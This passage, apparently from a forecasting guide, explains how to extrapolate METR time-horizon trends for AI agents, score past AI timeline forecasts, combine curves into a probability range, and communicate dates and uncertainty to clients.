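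An earlier starting point gives a different ranking. In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of seven months, when the best horizon was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. By August, a commenter on a forecasting post had described a "recent faster trend" of about four months. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

| Model | Measured | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
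|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 101 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes | 143 minutes | 279 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 27 hours | 8 hours | 36 hours |

This time the shorter window gave a far better forecast. The published long-run trend was one doubling too low after nine months and about two doublings too low after a year. A forecaster who learned from 2025 to trust the shortest window would have chosen the 88.6-day doubling time in January 2026 and probably overshot.

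Two starting points are too few to give a reliable error rate. Epoch AI's expanding-window test is more systematic, but it covers forecasts of no more than 12 months, and all the scored models came out after the start of 2024. Many clients ask about dates two or three years away, and no one has yet been able to test the current trend over several separate periods of that length.

### Forecasts with dates on them

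Forecasts that combine trends with judgement can also be checked against what happened. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year is unusually easy to score because it gave percentiles: 15 hours at the 20th, 24 hours at the 50th and 40 hours at the 80th.

In March, after Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, Cotra wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

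The January range now looks better than the March correction. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, and at 110 days per doubling it would grow to 35 hours by 31 December, still inside the range. Faisal described GPT-6 Astra's level more loosely as "about a work week", or 40 hours, which would be at the 80th percentile. A horizon of 100 hours is almost two doublings above METR's figure.

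Differences between task suites could explain part of that gap. The March guess also started from a poorly measured point, since the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide. Going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December takes about three doublings in 329 days, or about 108 days each. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is almost the same, so the starting level was most likely the main error in the March guess.

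Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, moved toward longer timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (August 2025). Greenblatt had thought it plausible that large increases in reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The doubling time in 2025 had been about 135 days, shorter than the 185 days of 2024 but longer than in the most aggressive case. Greenblatt cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

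That pace gives 15.5 hours by 20 November 2026 if it starts from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, which is 0.8 doublings below METR's result. Starting from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes gives 24 hours, which is almost right. The measured error therefore depends on which starting estimate the scorer uses, so anyone keeping a record of past errors should save both the measurement the forecaster had at the time and the later revision.

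The review also forecast a horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 110 days, the horizon would now reach 80 hours in May 2027.

Todd (2026) makes a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table gives some individual results.

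| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
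| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within their intervals. If those were 80% intervals and the errors were independent, chance alone would produce at least two misses about a quarter of the time. The size and direction of the misses are more informative, since both forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

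Todd gives two reasons that apply directly to curve fitting. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. The faster trend continued. Todd also did not at first treat low scores on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases. Someone who reads the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect the next two points to take as long.

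### A forecast from sigmoid fits

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested a more mechanical method. They extended the trend in models' Elo ratings over release dates, then used an S-curve to convert each rating into an expected score on an agent benchmark. Elo ratings come from people comparing the answers of two chatbots. A backtest on 38 models supported this two-step method.

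"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with little special engineering around the model would score 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers measured about 74% for the same model with a minimal setup. The forecast was about six points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for the simple ones.

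A plausible cause of both errors is that the models had learned to do much of what the special engineering used to add, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The researchers had warned that the method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. A backtest on earlier models could not reveal a change in how agents work, because that change had barely begun.

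### Do the errors run one way?

Most recent benchmark forecasts that missed predicted slower progress than occurred. Models passed the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' S-curve within months, and the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the project saw in November. These misses might lead a forecaster to move every date earlier.

These misses are not independent, however, because forecasters who expected the pace of 2019 to 2023 to continue were all surprised by the same acceleration. So even a long list of 2025 forecasts that were too slow counts for little more than one error. Also, the easiest forecasts to score are about benchmarks, where developers have trained their models hardest.

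Some forecasts were too fast. In the comments on tdko's thread in August 2025, one reader noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. METR's figure for Opus 4.5, released in November, was 42 minutes, which is 2.5 doublings lower. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85% by the end of August, when the best model scored 75%.

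Forecasts about real work have erred in the same direction. Besides the factor of 33 for OpenAI, Naam found that benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long as Google's internal horizon, and that the horizon on the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's. Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. A client asking about a benchmark therefore has some reason to move the date earlier, while one asking about the firm's own work has at least as much reason to move it later.

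Correcting a forecast by the full size of the last miss is risky in either direction, because any single miss combines a lasting bias with luck, measurement error and the timing of releases. Greenblatt moved his forecast later after a year of progress slower than the most aggressive case, and AI research then sped up. Cotra raised her median forecast from 24 hours to more than 100 after one strong result, and the next measurements were much closer to 24.

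A simple rule from statistics separates the two. After *n* independent misses, the share of the average miss to correct is:

*n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is the forecaster's estimate of the variance of the one-off errors divided by the variance of the lasting bias. If the two variances are equal, *k* is 1, and a single miss justifies correcting half of it. Three independent misses justify correcting three quarters. On a logarithmic scale, halfway from 24 to 100 hours is 49 hours, which would have been a better guess in March than 100.

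This correction moves the centre of the range, but the misses should also widen it. Most of the extra width has to come from the choices that the printed interval leaves out.

### Averaging over windows

When a forecaster averages the forecasts from several windows, as Pesaran and Pick did, their errors partly cancel.

How much they cancel depends on how closely the errors are related. If two forecasts have the same typical error *s* and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

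*s* × √((1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2)

Averaging two fits whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the typical error by 13%. Fits to windows that end on the same day share their newest models, so the correlation is probably higher, and at 0.8 the cut is only 5%. Averaging mainly protects against choosing a bad window.

Averaging the growth rates from METR's three windows gives a doubling time of 125 days, which predicts 39 hours for 20 November 2026 (an error of 0.5 doublings) and 28 hours for 20 September (an error of less than 0.1). Both errors are far smaller than that of the 2024 window. But an average can still be badly wrong when growth continues at one of the two paces, as Todd's halfway forecasts, also a kind of average, were too slow.

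An average also gives only one date. The disagreement between the windows is evidence about how uncertain the date is, and averaging removes it.

### Mixing whole distributions

A mixture keeps the disagreement. The forecaster gives each curve a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right one to use, and a range of its own. The chance that the target has arrived by a date is then:

total chance = (weight 1 × chance on curve 1) + (weight 2 × chance on curve 2) + …

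The 10th percentile is the date at which this total reaches 10%, and the other percentiles follow in the same way.

Averaging the ends of two curves' ranges can give a range that is unlikely under both curves. Suppose one curve gives an 80% range of 2027 to 2028, another gives 2031 to 2032, and the client considers them equally likely. Averaging the ends gives 2029 to 2030, which is outside both ranges. An equal mixture of the two forecasts gives a range of 2027 to 2032, with little probability in the middle.

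The variance of a mixture shows what averaging the ends leaves out:

total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between their centres

Averaging the ends keeps something like the first term and drops the second, which is the larger of the two when the curves disagree strongly.

### A worked range for one working year

The client's target here is a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, on tasks like METR's. The forecast starts from 27 hours on 20 November 2026, which leaves 6.2 doublings. Delays for reliability, messier work and adoption are additional.

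The mixture uses six curves, which pair each of the three doubling times in METR's January figures (196.5, 130.8 and 88.6 days) with two shapes. In one shape the doubling time stays fixed, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

Each curve also needs a range, because even a well-chosen curve misses. In the two backtests, the closest curve was usually within 0.4 doublings after a year or more, but it missed Opus 4.6 by 0.8. The example therefore allows a typical error of 0.7 doublings for the starting level and the scatter between models. METR's January interval implies a further error of about 10% in the slope, or 0.6 doublings over this distance. The square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors is 0.9 doublings, or 15% of the distance. The example applies that 15% to every wait, on a logarithmic scale.

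The weights are judgements:

- **Fixed doubling time: 75%.** This is the simplest curve, and no other shape has clearly beaten it. The three windows get 25% each, because the two backtests favoured different ones.
- **Accelerating curve: 20%.** Greenblatt put the chance that acceleration would double the average pace before month-long tasks at 10% or 15%, and reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%. The 10% shortening used here is a milder acceleration than that, but the two estimates give a rough idea of how far informed people disagree. The windows share the 20% equally.
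- **Not within five years: 5%.** The 2019 window already covers a return to the older, slower pace, which *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected. The 5% is for something worse, such as a technical ceiling, a long shortage of computing power or a law that halts development.

The last column of the table shows each curve's chance of reaching the target within 26 months.

| Curve | Weight | Central wait | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance within 26 months |
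|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from 2019 | 25% | 40.1 months | 33.1 to 48.6 | Under 1% |
| Fixed, from 2023 | 25% | 26.7 months | 22.0 to 32.3 | 43% |
| Fixed, from 2024 | 25% | 18.1 months | 14.9 to 21.9 | 99% |
| Accelerating, from 2019 | 6.7% | 31.0 months | 25.6 to 37.6 | 12% |
| Accelerating, from 2023 | 6.7% | 20.6 months | 17.0 to 25.0 | 94% |
| Accelerating, from 2024 | 6.7% | 14.0 months | 11.5 to 16.9 | Almost 100% |
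| Not within five years | 5% | – | – | 0% |

Multiplying each weight by the chance in the last column and adding the results gives 49%, so the median is just after 26 months. Repeating the sum for other dates gives the three percentiles:

- **10th percentile:** 16 months, or March 2028
- **50th percentile:** 26 months, or January 2029
- **90th percentile:** 46 months, or September 2030

The 80% range is 30 months wide. METR's 95% interval for the 2023 window, applied to the same target, is only 11 months wide, from September 2028 to August 2029. About four fifths of the variance in the mixture comes from differences between the curves' centres.

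The weighted averages of the six curves' 10th and 90th percentiles would give a range of 22 to 33 months. Under the mixture, the date has about a 30% chance of falling in that range, although a forecaster could easily present it as an 80% range.

Past errors provide a rough check on the range's width. The three central forecasts in the November backtest had a typical error of 1.1 doublings after a year. With three years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula scales that to about 1.8 doublings over the middle window's 27-month wait, which gives an 80% range of 17 to 37 months. The mixture's range starts close to the same point but ends nine months later, because the mixture gives a quarter of its weight to a fixed doubling time of 196.5 days.

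### What happens when the weights change

No calculation can determine the weights, so the forecaster should write them down before working out any dates and then show the results of other reasonable weights. Each row of the next table changes one part of the mixture. When the windows have unequal weights, the same split applies to both shapes.

| Weights | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
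|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 16 months | 26 months | 46 months |
| 2019 window cut to 10%, the others 45% each | 15 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 2019 window raised to 50%, the others 25% each | 17 months | 31 months | 47 months |
| Accelerating curve raised to 40%, fixed cut to 55% | 15 months | 25 months | 44 months |
| Not within five years raised to 15% | 16 months | 28 months | After November 2031 |

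The median varies by up to nine months across these rows, while the fastest and slowest single curves are 26 months apart. The early end of the range hardly moves, because the fastest curves determine it in every row. Doubling the weight on acceleration has less effect than changing the weight on the 2019 window.

The last row has no date for the 90th percentile because the chance of "not within five years" exceeds 10%, which puts that percentile beyond the end of the forecast. In such cases, the forecaster should write "after November 2031" instead of inventing a date. A weight of 15% on that outcome is easy to defend. By the version of Lindy's law used for S-curves, a trend that began in 2019 has about a 40% chance of ending within five years, although it could reach the target before it ends or give way to slower growth that still gets there in time.

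New results can also change the weights. By Bayes' rule, each curve's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by how probable it made the result. Suppose the three windows started with equal weights in January and each forecast had a typical error of 0.75 doublings. The November result would then change the weights as follows:

| Window starts | Model released 20 November | Model released 20 September |
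|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 46% | 29% |
| 2023 | 50% | 52% |
| 2024 | 4% | 20% |

Moving the release date by two months multiplies the weight on the 2024 window by five, and the calculation doesn't yet allow for the change of tasks. If 27 hours corresponds to 52 on the old scale, the 2024 window should get more weight than the 2019 window. Equal weights are therefore still reasonable after this one result. They should change once several models have results on the same tasks and the forecaster has checked their release dates.

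## How to state the forecast and its uncertainty

The worked forecast for a one-working-year horizon has a median of January 2029 and an 80% range from March 2028 to September 2030. Most clients will not look at the six curves behind those dates. They will read a board paper containing only a sentence or two about the forecast, which a colleague may have shortened from the adviser's text. People have already misunderstood well-known AI forecasts that reached them as short summaries.

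### Documented misreadings

The first common misinterpretation on METR's list is that the time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own. A client who misreads November's 27-hour figure this way might expect agents to run unattended for more than a day. The figure means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 27 hours. Faisal's headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, correctly refers to human working time but omits the chance of success.

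Newspapers made a subtler mistake with *AI 2027*. In January 2026, after its authors had released a new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in this and similar articles:

- Four newspapers compared the year that the authors had considered most likely in April 2025 with a date that the new model gave when every input had its median value.
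- The same four treated that date as Daniel Kokotajlo's view, although the website had calculated it with Eli Lifland's inputs.
- Three publications implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date.

The most likely year is the mode, or the peak of the distribution. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Running a model with median inputs gives another date, which can differ a lot from the median of many simulations.

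Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, the delay was about two and a half years. Measured from the most likely year (the mode), 2027, to the new median, it looks like three and a half years. The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame for the confusion, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode prominently. Its website now shows Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

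The worked forecast could cause the same confusion. Its median is January 2029, but its mode is about May 2028, because the curves that give early dates have narrow ranges and so produce a tall peak. An adviser who quoted the mode this month and the median next month would seem to have moved the forecast eight months later, even though it hadn't changed. The forecast has no mean, because 5% of the probability is on "not within five years", which has no date.

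Authors can also mislead readers with their own titles. In November, Lifland and colleagues called their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. In the text, they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Someone who reads only the title sees the confident 2027 date that the group had objected to in January.

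### What a bare doubling time leaves out

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, considers two of its results the most important: a doubling time of six to seven months, and a one-month horizon in 2030 if that trend continues. An official could copy both into a briefing in one line. Readers of the briefing would not know the success rate, the fitting window, the range or the date of the newest data, and each of these matters:

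- **Success rate.** Both figures are for 50% success. With a slope of 0.6, requiring 80% would add 3.3 doublings, or about 22 months at six and a half months each.
- **Fitting window.** The trend starts in 2019. Windows that start later give shorter doubling times.
- **Range.** The briefing gives no interval, and even METR's own interval leaves out uncertainty about the window.
- **Data cut-off.** The 2030 date comes from models available in early 2025. The same long-run pace, restarted from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, gives July 2028.

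The doubling time had not changed, but the forecast date moved by at least a year and a half because newer models were well above the old trend line. A briefing that quotes a date from last year's extrapolation may therefore be outdated even if its doubling time is still correct.

Anyone who passes on a doubling time should include at least these four details, which fit in a short sentence: "METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) across models released since 2023, as of January 2026."

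### Forecast or projection?

In accounting, a forecast is what the people responsible for it expect to happen, while a projection is what would follow from a stated assumption, whether or not anyone expects it to hold. "We expect sales of £10 million next year" is a forecast. "If the new factory opens in March, sales will be £14 million" is a projection, and it can be correct even if the factory never opens.

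A curve extended at a fixed rate is a projection. For example, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach one working year in October 2028. This projection becomes a forecast only when someone says that they expect the pace to continue and how sure they are.

Central banks have had trouble with this distinction. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review the Bank commissioned, Bernanke (2024) separates unconditional forecasts, which predict what will happen, from conditional ones, which depend on particular assumptions. The Bank's main forecast is conditional because it assumes that interest rates will follow market expectations and that the government will do only what it has announced.

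In August 2022 this meant assuming that the government would not help households with high energy prices, although most people expected it to. The Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession. In February 2021 it had projected high unemployment because the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, was officially due to end, although people widely expected the government to extend it. Bernanke concludes that the Bank's own committee members almost certainly didn't think such forecasts were the most reasonable. If the Bank has to publish a forecast it doesn't believe, he wants it to add warnings "sufficient to penetrate media coverage".

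The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output separately from its forecasters' "all-things-considered" views. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, Lifland's median was about a year and a half earlier, because Lifland thought the model should have included the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A client who sees both dates and the reason for the gap can decide how much to trust the adjustment.

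In the worked forecast, each of the six curves is a projection, and their weighted combination is a forecast only because someone has vouched for the weights. An adviser who isn't willing to vouch for weights can still give the client several projections, labelled as such, but shouldn't call any of them the expected date.

### Do ranges cost an adviser trust?

Advisers often leave out the range because they fear it will make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people.

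In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings, with trust rated from 1 to 7.

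| Rating | Figure only | With a numeric range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People noticed the numeric range but trusted the number almost as much as they did without it, and the small drop was not statistically significant. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number by one point. Across the four online experiments combined, numeric ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal warnings lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

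In one of the later experiments, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after that figure did not significantly reduce trust in it, but giving the range without the central figure did. An adviser should therefore give the median with the range. Writing "an estimated 116,000" had no effect on trust either, but only because readers did not notice that "estimated" meant the figure was uncertain.

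van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of a range, and found no significant change in how uncertain people thought the number was. Without something to compare it with, readers apparently can't tell whether a range is wide. A client may likewise not realise that 30 months is wide for this kind of forecast. It helps to set it beside the 11 months that METR's interval alone would give.

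The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain but did not trust it or the statisticians any less.

These experiments were about present facts, not future dates, and the participants were members of the public with no decision to make. A client who has paid for a date may react less calmly. But readers still trusted the central estimate for the fall in unemployment when the highest figure in the range was nearly 13 times the lowest. The results give advisers little reason to hide a range and good reason to avoid vague warnings such as "this could be somewhat earlier or later".

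### How readers understand "likely"

Probability words are the usual alternative to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended. Its 223 volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and said what probability they thought each was meant to convey. One group received no definitions, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two others saw a numeric range next to the word in every sentence.

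When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definition. A quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's maximum. Adding numbers to the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside the definition to 41% and the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. The table of definitions helped much less, which suggests that a glossary at the back of a report won't fix the problem.

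A later study with almost 11,000 participants and 17 languages found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. According to Fordham University, most read "very likely" as around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Changing the definitions to match ordinary usage also raised the share of correct readings, from 26% to about 40% in the Australian and British samples.

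An error of that size can shift a client's reading of an AI forecast by a year. Suppose an adviser writes that a one-year horizon is "very likely by September 2030", meaning 90%, and the client understands 70%. In the worked forecast, the chance reaches 70% in September 2029, a year earlier than the client believes.

Readers misinterpreted probability words four times in ten even when the text included numbers, so a forecast should never rely on words alone. Budescu recommends using both, as in "very likely (over 90%)", since some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. For a date, the number can come first, and the word is often unnecessary.

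Describing the event vaguely also makes a forecast harder to interpret. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the event may affect how people read the probability, although the sentences differed in other ways too. "AI can do a year's work" is vaguer than either, so two clients could agree that its probability is 50% and still expect quite different things.

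AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, offers a useful format in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* It advises against reducing a survey to the median year and suggests giving two points on the distribution, such as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and "probably (80%)" by 2103. It also allows a shorter version, "most likely" between 2048 and 2103, but this is worse because few readers would guess that "most likely" here means a 60% chance.

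### What the Bank of England did with its charts

A chart can show the whole range at once. Since the 1990s the Bank of England has published fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from the central forecast to show how likely different outcomes are. Bernanke praised their original purpose but recommended that the Bank drop them, for several reasons:

- The width started from the Bank's past errors, which Bernanke considered defensible, but the committee then adjusted the width and the tilt with little or no data behind the changes. The result conveyed "a false sense of precision".
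- The committee adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically checking that they were consistent with each other.
- The public paid little attention to the charts, and news reports rarely showed them.

Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to replace its fan charts with a plain discussion of risks, a record of its past errors and a few alternative scenarios. A scenario shows what would happen if a main assumption were wrong, and how policy might respond. It also gives people a reason for the uncertainty, which a fan chart's shaded band does not.

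The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of the review's recommendations, but it has not fully followed this one. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explain that the Bank is keeping the fan charts "for now" and basing them on past forecast errors. The committee no longer adjusts the charts by judgement; it describes the balance of risks in words instead. In its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank also publicly tests how accurate its forecasts have been and whether they have been biased.

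Scenarios have become more prominent in the Bank of England's forecasts. In April 2026, when war in Iran made energy prices hard to predict, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, according to Reuters (2026). By November, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again gave a central projection, alongside two scenarios.

An adviser on AI timelines should copy the record of past errors and the scenarios, but has less reason to express judgements in words instead of numbers. Readers interpret the same words differently, and they trust a figure less when it comes with a verbal warning. Bernanke complained that the committee's judgements looked like measurements. An adviser can fix that and still give numbers by publishing the weights and labelling them as judgements.

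Dhami and colleagues distinguish sensitivity tests from scenarios. A sensitivity test changes one assumption and recalculates, while a scenario also explains why events might go that way. "The date is March 2030 if the data start in 2019" is a sensitivity test. A scenario for the same date might describe a shortage of computing power for experiments that slows researchers down and returns progress to its long-run pace. Unlike the choice of start year, such a shortage would have signs the client could watch for.

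Readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast. *AI 2027* was a scenario with a year in its title, and journalists treated that year as a confident prediction. An adviser should therefore give each scenario a probability, or at least say whether they expect it to happen. If an adviser presents three scenarios without probabilities, many clients will take the middle one as the forecast.

### What a client statement must contain

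A statement that a client can use and later check needs seven things:

1. **The event.** Name the measure, the kind of task, the success rate and the threshold, so that two people looking at the same result would agree whether the event has happened.
2. **The data cut-off.** Give the date of the newest result and the starting level. If the growth rate comes from older data than the starting level, say so.
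3. **The window and the curve.** Name the years of data and whether the doubling time stays fixed. If the forecast combines several curves, say who chose the weights.
4. **The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles.** Put them together at the start, because a reader may copy only the first lines. They come from adding up the weighted curves.
5. **The same date under other windows.** This shows the client how much depends on a choice that the data can't settle.
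6. **What the forecast leaves out.** For most clients, the main omissions are the difference between benchmark tasks and their own work, and the time they need to adopt new tools.
7. **What would change it.** Name a result that the client could look up, and a date for checking it.

A poor statement might read:

> AI doubles every three months, so by 2028 it will be able to do a year's work on its own.

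Most of this sentence needs fixing. "AI" has no unit, so it is unclear what doubles. Three months is ByteDance's estimate for learning speed on EdgeBench, which has little to do with task length, but the figure could also be METR's 3.6 months rounded down. Over the 6.2 doublings needed to reach a working year, that rounding alone would make the forecast date almost four months too early. "On its own" repeats the misreading that METR warns about, and the sentence doesn't give a success rate.

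Some readers will take "by 2028" to mean before 2028 begins, and others before it ends. In the worked forecast, the chance of reaching a one-year horizon is about 3% under the first reading and 47% under the second.

The word "so" presents a projection as if it were a forecast, since it assumes that the pace will continue and nobody takes responsibility for that assumption. A better version takes about 140 words:

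> We give a 50% chance that by early 2029 a public AI model will succeed half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person 2,000 hours (one working year), as METR measures them. The chance is 10% by early 2028 and 90% by autumn 2030. We start from METR's result of 27 hours (20 November 2026) and weight six growth curves by judgement. If the doubling time stays fixed, METR's growth rates from January 2026 give early 2030 using data since 2019, early 2029 using data since 2023, or mid-2028 using data since 2024. The forecast does not cover when AI could do your own work, because we have not modelled your tasks, the success rate you need or the time to adopt agents. We will revise it if METR's best result in November 2027 is below 100 or above 470 hours, or if METR changes its tasks.

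The first sentence contains two probabilities, the 50% chance of the date and the model's success half the time. Writing one as a percentage and the other in words makes them harder to confuse. The limits of 100 and 470 hours are roughly where the horizon would be after a year at the slowest and fastest of the three fixed doubling times. A result outside these limits would mean the frontier had moved more slowly or more quickly than any of the three curves.

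The first paragraph can stand alone if a colleague has room for only one line. The adviser should also write that short version, because otherwise someone else will write it.

### "A range is no use to me"

Some clients will object that they have to sign a contract or set a budget, and a 30-month range like "some time between 2028 and 2030" doesn't tell them what to do. This view has some support, since the people Bernanke interviewed in the media and financial markets mostly saw little value in the fan charts, even for teaching the public about uncertainty.

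Most decisions have a date attached, and the same forecast can give the probability for that date. Suppose a firm is choosing between a one-year, a two-year and a three-year contract for outside software work, and would regret being tied in once models reach a one-year horizon. If the contract starts on 20 November 2026, the chance that models reach that horizon before it ends is about 1% for the one-year contract, 43% for the two-year and 74% for the three-year. The firm can use these probabilities to weigh the cost of being tied in against the discount for a longer contract.

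A two-year contract ending in November 2028 has a 43% chance of running too long. Stating only the median date of January 2029 would hide that risk, because the contract ends two months earlier.

The range also shows which arrival dates are unlikely. A 1% chance of arrival within a year is a strong claim, and it may be the most useful part of the forecast for a client who has been reading excited headlines. If the adviser gives only the median, the client has to guess how unlikely an early arrival is.

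Some clients would make the same decision at either end of the range, so they don't need a more exact forecast.

### "Numbers promise too much"

The opposite objection is that percentages make a guess look like a measurement. Budescu notes that most people avoid precise numbers for this reason, and Bernanke criticised the fan charts on similar grounds. The weights in the worked forecast are judgements, and nobody has a long enough record of AI forecasts to show that such judgements are well calibrated. Stating a 10% chance suggests that the adviser can distinguish it from 5% or 20%, which may not be true.

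Replacing the numbers with words leaves the forecast just as uncertain and makes it unclear what the adviser meant. One reader may take "likely by 2029" to mean 55% and another 90%, so the phrase is no more modest than "70% by 2029". It is also harder to check afterwards, which benefits the adviser more than the client.

A statement should be only as precise as its evidence, as Budescu and colleagues propose. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, but the METR author wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. "About five hours" would have been a fairer description. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference between 3.5 and 6.5 hours moves a forecast date by about three months.

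The model statement gives the median as "early 2029" rather than "January 2029" because reasonable changes to the weights move it by up to nine months, so naming a month would overstate the forecast's precision. Percentages should be rounded to the nearest five or ten for the same reason, except near zero, where the difference between 1% and 5% may matter to the client.

Rounding can go too far. Budescu and colleagues also gave some readers narrower numeric ranges than the IPCC's standard ones, such as a band of ten percentage points for "likely", and those readers' own estimates of the possible values narrowed too. Clients will notice real differences in precision if the adviser provides them. A forecast for a target two doublings away should have a narrower range and a more exact date than one for a target six doublings away, and using "in the next few years" for both hides that difference.

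## Choosing a planning date and revising it

In the worked forecast, the median date for a one-working-year horizon is January 2029. A client's planning date is the date by which it chooses to be ready. This depends on the forecast and on how bad it would be for the client to be ready too late or too early, so two clients who accept the same forecast can sensibly plan for different years.

### The planning rule

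Suppose that each month unprepared after the event costs a client *a*, and each month of readiness before it costs *b*. Early readiness might mean paying for licences that nobody uses yet, or training staff on tools that will change before they need them. Let *F* be the probability that the event has happened by a given date. Planning for one month later saves *b* if the event has not happened by then and costs *a* if it has. The extra month pays on average as long as:

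*b* × (1 − *F*) > *a* × *F*

The best planning date is the one at which the two sides are equal:

*F* = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

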